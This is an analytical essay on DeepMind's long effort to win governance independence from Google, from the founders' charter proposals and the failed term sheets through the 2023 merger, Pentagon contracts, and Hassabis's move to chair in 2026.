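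The founders argued that the shareholders of one company should not control AGI. Whoever owns AGI could become extraordinarily powerful, and company directors have to put their shareholders' interests first. A charter would at least have allowed DeepMind's directors to turn down a profitable use of the technology because it was bad for everybody else.

Hassabis and Suleyman wanted independence for different reasons. According to Olson, Hassabis planned to stop improving his models when AGI was close and call in the world's best scientists to work out how to contain them. He suggested the mathematician Terence Tao and compared the group to the Avengers. This plan required the power to pause development, which a parent company racing its competitors might well refuse to grant. Suleyman thought the plan put too much faith in theory. He wanted people to govern the technology, which required trustees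 and public accountability.

Olson asks whether the founders were protecting the world or their own control, and reports that some employees thought they were naive to expect to spend Google's money and keep control of what it paid for. The suspicion is fair, because a former manager told her that DeepMind's ethics team, which was supposed to grow to 25 people within a year, reached only 15 because the leadership was so absorbed in separating from Google. But the founders were offering an exclusive licence in return for the money, and they would have held only three of the nine seats, when they could have asked for more if they had only wanted power.

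According to Mallaby, Pichai objected because AI was central to Google's search engine and to its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies, and because Google should not lose its scientists. Brin's distrust of outside overseers also weighed against the plan. A licence could have addressed much of the concern about search and cloud, because Google does not need to own a lab to use its inventions. But Pichai's concern about the scientists was hard to answer, because no licence could make them work on what Google needed next or stop them from spending a decade on nuclear fusion.

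DeepMind's successes kept strengthening his case. In May 2017 AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in Wuzhen, China, and won all three games. Olson writes that Google hoped the event would help it return to the Chinese market, and Schmidt used the stage to promote TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI. Hassabis had shown Alphabet how valuable the lab was while he was trying to separate it from the company.

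*Book review* says Mallaby's reporting shows considerable tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017 and makes Pichai sound a bit short-sighted about AI's potential. The reviewer thinks Page and Brin understood it better but were no longer active enough in the company to compensate. Pichai clearly thought AI mattered, or he would have had little reason to keep DeepMind. He seems to have valued it for the products it could improve in the next few years, while Hassabis was negotiating over AI that did not exist yet.

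### The staff announcement and the 2018 term sheet

The founders told their employees about the plan before they had a deal. According to Olson, Hassabis and Suleyman presented the global interest company to more than 300 people at a retreat at a remote hotel and conference centre in Scotland, and said the separation would be complete by September 2017. People who were there told her that the staff loved the plan, under which they would keep a technology company's pay and perks while working on the world's largest problems.

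Mallaby dates the announcement to June 2017 and Olson to May. June is more likely, because Olson also says the announcement came a few weeks after the match against Ke Jie, which ended on 27 May.

The founders asked everyone to keep the plan secret, even from colleagues. Olson reports that employees sometimes had to call it "watermelon" or discuss it only on encrypted apps such as Signal, and that some managers advised them to avoid Gmail. These precautions suggest some distrust of Google, even though it had supposedly agreed to the plan.

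Google did not honour what the founders had announced. September passed, and managers kept telling staff that the separation was six months away. The engineers began to doubt it, both because of the delay and because the plan was vague. Suleyman wanted the new rules to bind Google legally, but according to Olson neither he nor the other leaders could explain how. Nobody could say clearly whether DeepMind could sue if Google used its technology for military purposes. This was a practical question, because in 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help drones identify targets. Managers also asked employees to draft guidelines against using the technology for "bad purposes", but no one could say exactly what those were.

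The plan reached Alphabet's board of directors in a presentation in early 2018, according to Mallaby. Alphabet had bought DeepMind outright and covered its losses, and the directors would now be giving up control of its research and promising it $15 billion. The directors had to answer to shareholders, but Page and Brin, the company's founders, held a majority of the votes through a special class of shares, so they had the power to back the plan if they wanted it enough.

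A new term sheet followed in early 2018, for a global interest company with $15 billion from Google over ten years. Olson dates a term sheet for the same sum to before the Scottish retreat. She may have merged the 2016 and 2018 documents, since she describes only one and Mallaby describes two. If Olson's order is right, the founders already had a written promise of the money when they told 300 people at the retreat about their independence. In Mallaby's account, Google did not put that sum on paper until months later.

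Hassabis repeatedly told colleagues, with some pleasure, that Pichai had signed the term sheet himself. It was not legally binding, and the lawyers still had to turn it into a contract.

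## How the talks ended, and who has overseen DeepMind since (2018–2026)

The term sheet that Pichai signed in early 2018 never became a contract. John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google, left for Apple that April, and the deal then collapsed, according to Mallaby. The founders also approached Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, without success. They then went back to asking to separate only the research side.

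By the end of 2018, DeepMind had less to offer in the talks because Google was already taking over the Streams team, a large part of the applied work that Google would have received under Pichai's compromise. DeepMind's research side had still gained no independence in return. Suleyman, on leave since August 2019, left DeepMind that December for a job at Google.

Public accounts of the talks between 2019 and 2021 give few details, so it is hard to tell who was still negotiating for either company or how close the two companies came to agreeing.

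### The end of the talks

In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, and the Wall Street Journal reported their failure on 21 May. The reporter, Olson, later wrote *Supremacy*, so the newspaper story and the book are not independent sources. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, lists some of the options that DeepMind's managers had put to Google, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofits use. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), their reason was still that a single company should not control AI that powerful.

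A partial spin-out would have given outside shareholders some of DeepMind's shares. Changing an English company's articles of association takes 75% of the votes, so with slightly more than a quarter they could have stopped Alphabet from rewriting the rules that protected an independent board.

### Review by Google's own executives

The Journal also reported that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article in The Verge, identifies it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, Google's highest review board. (The outside council that Google shut down after a week in 2019 had almost the same name.)

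The senior executives on the review council can tell a team to stop, which the health panel could not do. But they are also responsible for Google's results, and they work for the chief executive whose plans they may have to block. This made the council too close to Google, much as the original ethics board may have been too close to DeepMind. Neither company has disclosed whether the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement remained in force after the change.

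The agreement became harder to interpret in April 2023, when Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. OpenAI's ChatGPT had alarmed Google a few months earlier, and the company wanted to "significantly accelerate" its progress, as Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, Google DeepMind, which put him in charge of far more of Google's AI.

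The merger also made it much harder to separate DeepMind from Google. Every plan for independence had relied on identifying which people and code were DeepMind's. If the agreement still applied to whatever DeepMind creates, it might have covered Gemini, the family of models the combined lab builds for Google's products. But Google could have argued that the DeepMind named in the contract no longer existed.

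Inside the merged lab, a Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed research, projects and partnerships. According to Google DeepMind, two of its executives, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, chaired the council, which judged proposals against Google's AI principles. The council could hold projects to those principles, but Google had the power to rewrite them and did so in February 2025.

### The ban on military use

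Google had adopted the principles in 2018, after a backlash over its work on Project Maven. They ruled out applications including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. That year, DeepMind and its three founders also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. On 4 February 2025, Google announced in a post that Hassabis co-wrote that it had dropped the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance.

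An interviewer later told Hassabis that Google had signed a contract in 2014 not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. He did not dispute this, which lends some support to the newspaper accounts of the sale, though people often let an interviewer's premise pass. He replied that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He said "nothing's changed about our principles", because the test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes the exchange. It is by Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in June 2026 over Google's work for the Pentagon.

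Under the 2018 list, a reviewer had to decide whether a project was a weapon, but the test Hassabis described requires the reviewer to estimate and compare its benefits and harms. That leaves a company that wants a contract plenty of room to decide in its own favour. Courts apply balancing tests all the time, so Turner goes too far in arguing that a promise to weigh things up later is not a principle. But unlike a judge, a company reviewing its own contract stands to earn money by approving it.

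Internal review could still stop a project. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its submission had been successful. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Turner, who has reason to be harsh, cites this as a sign that the reviews are sometimes effective.

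In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes a statement that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner reads this statement as non-binding. The agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. This makes the balancing test very hard to apply, because a reviewer can't weigh the harm from a use nobody has told Google about.

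Hassabis does not seem to have been reluctant about Google's defence work in general. At a staff meeting in January he said he was "very comfortable" with the company's approach, according to the news site Claw Times, which describes a recording.

Refusing the Pentagon would also have had serious consequences. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Independent directors at DeepMind would have faced the same threat.

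### An attempt to influence the deal from inside

Turner had tried to get better terms by using vacation days to write a 25-page framework with two main rules. One required appropriate human control over each use of force. The other barred using AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on people who were not already specific subjects of investigation. A review body of seven senior staff, with two seats for Google's cloud division, would advise on contracts and could delay a deal by at most ten days.

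The body would have had no veto, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff would have disclosed every time management overruled it, and management would have had to give advance notice before dissolving it. Turner was trying to make it embarrassing to ignore an advisory board, roughly what the founders had hoped to achieve with their famous trustees.

Turner sent the framework to Hassabis, the lab's chief executive, on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. News of the Pentagon deal broke on 27 April, and Turner never learned of any evaluation. He acknowledges that readers cannot check his descriptions of private conversations, and there may have been a good reason for the silence that he didn't know about. Even so, the proposal had no visible effect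 on the contract.

Other employees tried collective pressure. More than 580 signed a letter to Pichai about the deal. Nolan reports that they signed after Google made the agreement, while Turner, who signed it, says the letter came just before the news broke. In May, a group of London staff started a campaign for union recognition. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. Winning compulsory recognition might not give staff much say over military contracts, because in Britain it covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays.

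### Hassabis becomes chairman

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Google did not name another chief executive for the lab. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer and Hassabis's colleague for 13 years, took charge as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

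Pichai and Hassabis (2026) gave their reasons in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of memos to staff. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on shaping the future of AGI, and that Google had to speed up its AI work. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. Both memos describe his role at the lab as advisory. Neither uses the word "safety" or mentions a board for him to chair or any decision that needs his consent.

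There were also less flattering reasons for a change. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the lab's next major model, had missed three release dates, and prominent researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Others were upset about losing some of DeepMind's separation from Alphabet. Google denied that power was shifting to California and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

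Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, notes that two competing explanations for Hassabis's move had appeared within a day of the news. They could both be true, since Hassabis may well have wanted to be rid of daily management and Pichai may have been glad to let him go.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to start Discovery Loop with several colleagues. The company is an independent public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Google is an investor. Dean told the New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for the same freedom, but Dean's request was much easier to grant because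 he was not trying to take an existing lab with him.

### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving a team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The report drew on an internal email and message board discussions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect their users psychologically. The transfer was due in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Despite that headline, the transfer does not seem to have included all of DeepMind's safety researchers.

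Members of the team feared they would become less independent and would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. Testers who learn about a new ability only when a model is nearly finished have little time to work out how it could go wrong. Some team members asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company said the move would bring its responsibility teams closer together and strengthen their ability to "inform safety for our models and products".

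Google had made the opposite argument two years earlier, in April 2024, when it moved its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built", as Pichai wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future*. Both arguments are reasonable, and a company can use either to justify the reorganisation it wants.

The staff's worries also had a precedent. In 2022 Google moved another ethics review team, RESIN, into the compliance unit of global affairs, calling this "more centralized governance". Some RESIN members feared that they would end up protecting Google more than its customers, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a WIRED article from early 2024. By then Google was breaking up the team. This doesn't prove that the 2026 transfer will weaken the testing, and three months is too short a time to tell.

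### The founders' verdict

The founders later told Mallaby that the talks had been futile. They had come to believe that influence inside the company protects safety better than a structure based on distrust.

Hassabis's argument that independent governance was not worth having is a serious one, though he had an obvious motive to make it, since he had lost a long negotiation and still worked for the company that had turned him down. After the 2023 merger he ran Google's main AI lab, whereas the 3-3-3 board would have given the founders a third of the votes at a smaller one. An executive can also change a project while it is still taking shape, but directors usually see it later, when they can do little more than approve or reject it.

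OpenAI provides the best evidence that a board's formal power can fail. Its nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. An independent DeepMind board would have faced the same kind of pressure from Google.

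However, OpenAI's directors at least forced a public confrontation, so everyone could see that they had tried to use their power and who had defeated them. If an executive argues against a project in private and loses, outsiders may never hear about it. They cannot enforce his influence or even tell whether he is using it.

The weapons ban shows another problem with relying on influence. Hassabis held his most powerful position yet when Google dropped its pledge, and he helped write the announcement. He may have been overruled and accepted the decision, but his public explanation is that the world had changed and so had his view of what it required. He may be right, but people who trusted the 2014 condition because they trusted Hassabis had no protection if he changed his mind. With a binding ban, he would have needed someone else's agreement.

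Independence for DeepMind probably would not have prevented the Pentagon deal. Google would have kept Brain and could have sold Brain's models to the military. A separate DeepMind might have kept its own inventions out of the contract if its licence to Google had excluded military use. This would have met the founders' condition, but it would have made little difference to people under surveillance.

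Hassabis's change of role in 2026 shows that the position that gave him influence was not guaranteed. Google replaced a chief executive with a senior vice president under Pichai without needing approval from any independent director or trustee. Kavukcuoglu may care about safety just as much, but he has neither Hassabis's standing as a founder nor the bargain Hassabis struck in 2014.

As Alphabet's chief scientist, Hassabis may have more say over the largest decisions than he had while running the lab. The change does not show that Google pushed him out or that he lost an argument about safety, and there is no evidence that he opposed moving the responsibility team.

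Hassabis does not seem content to rely on influence inside Google. In July 2026 he called for a Frontier AI Standards Body within the US government to govern the companies that build the most advanced models, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Rules for every frontier lab would answer one of the better objections to binding DeepMind alone, that its competitors would carry on regardless. They would also rest on distrust of the companies, which the founders had told Mallaby was a mistake.
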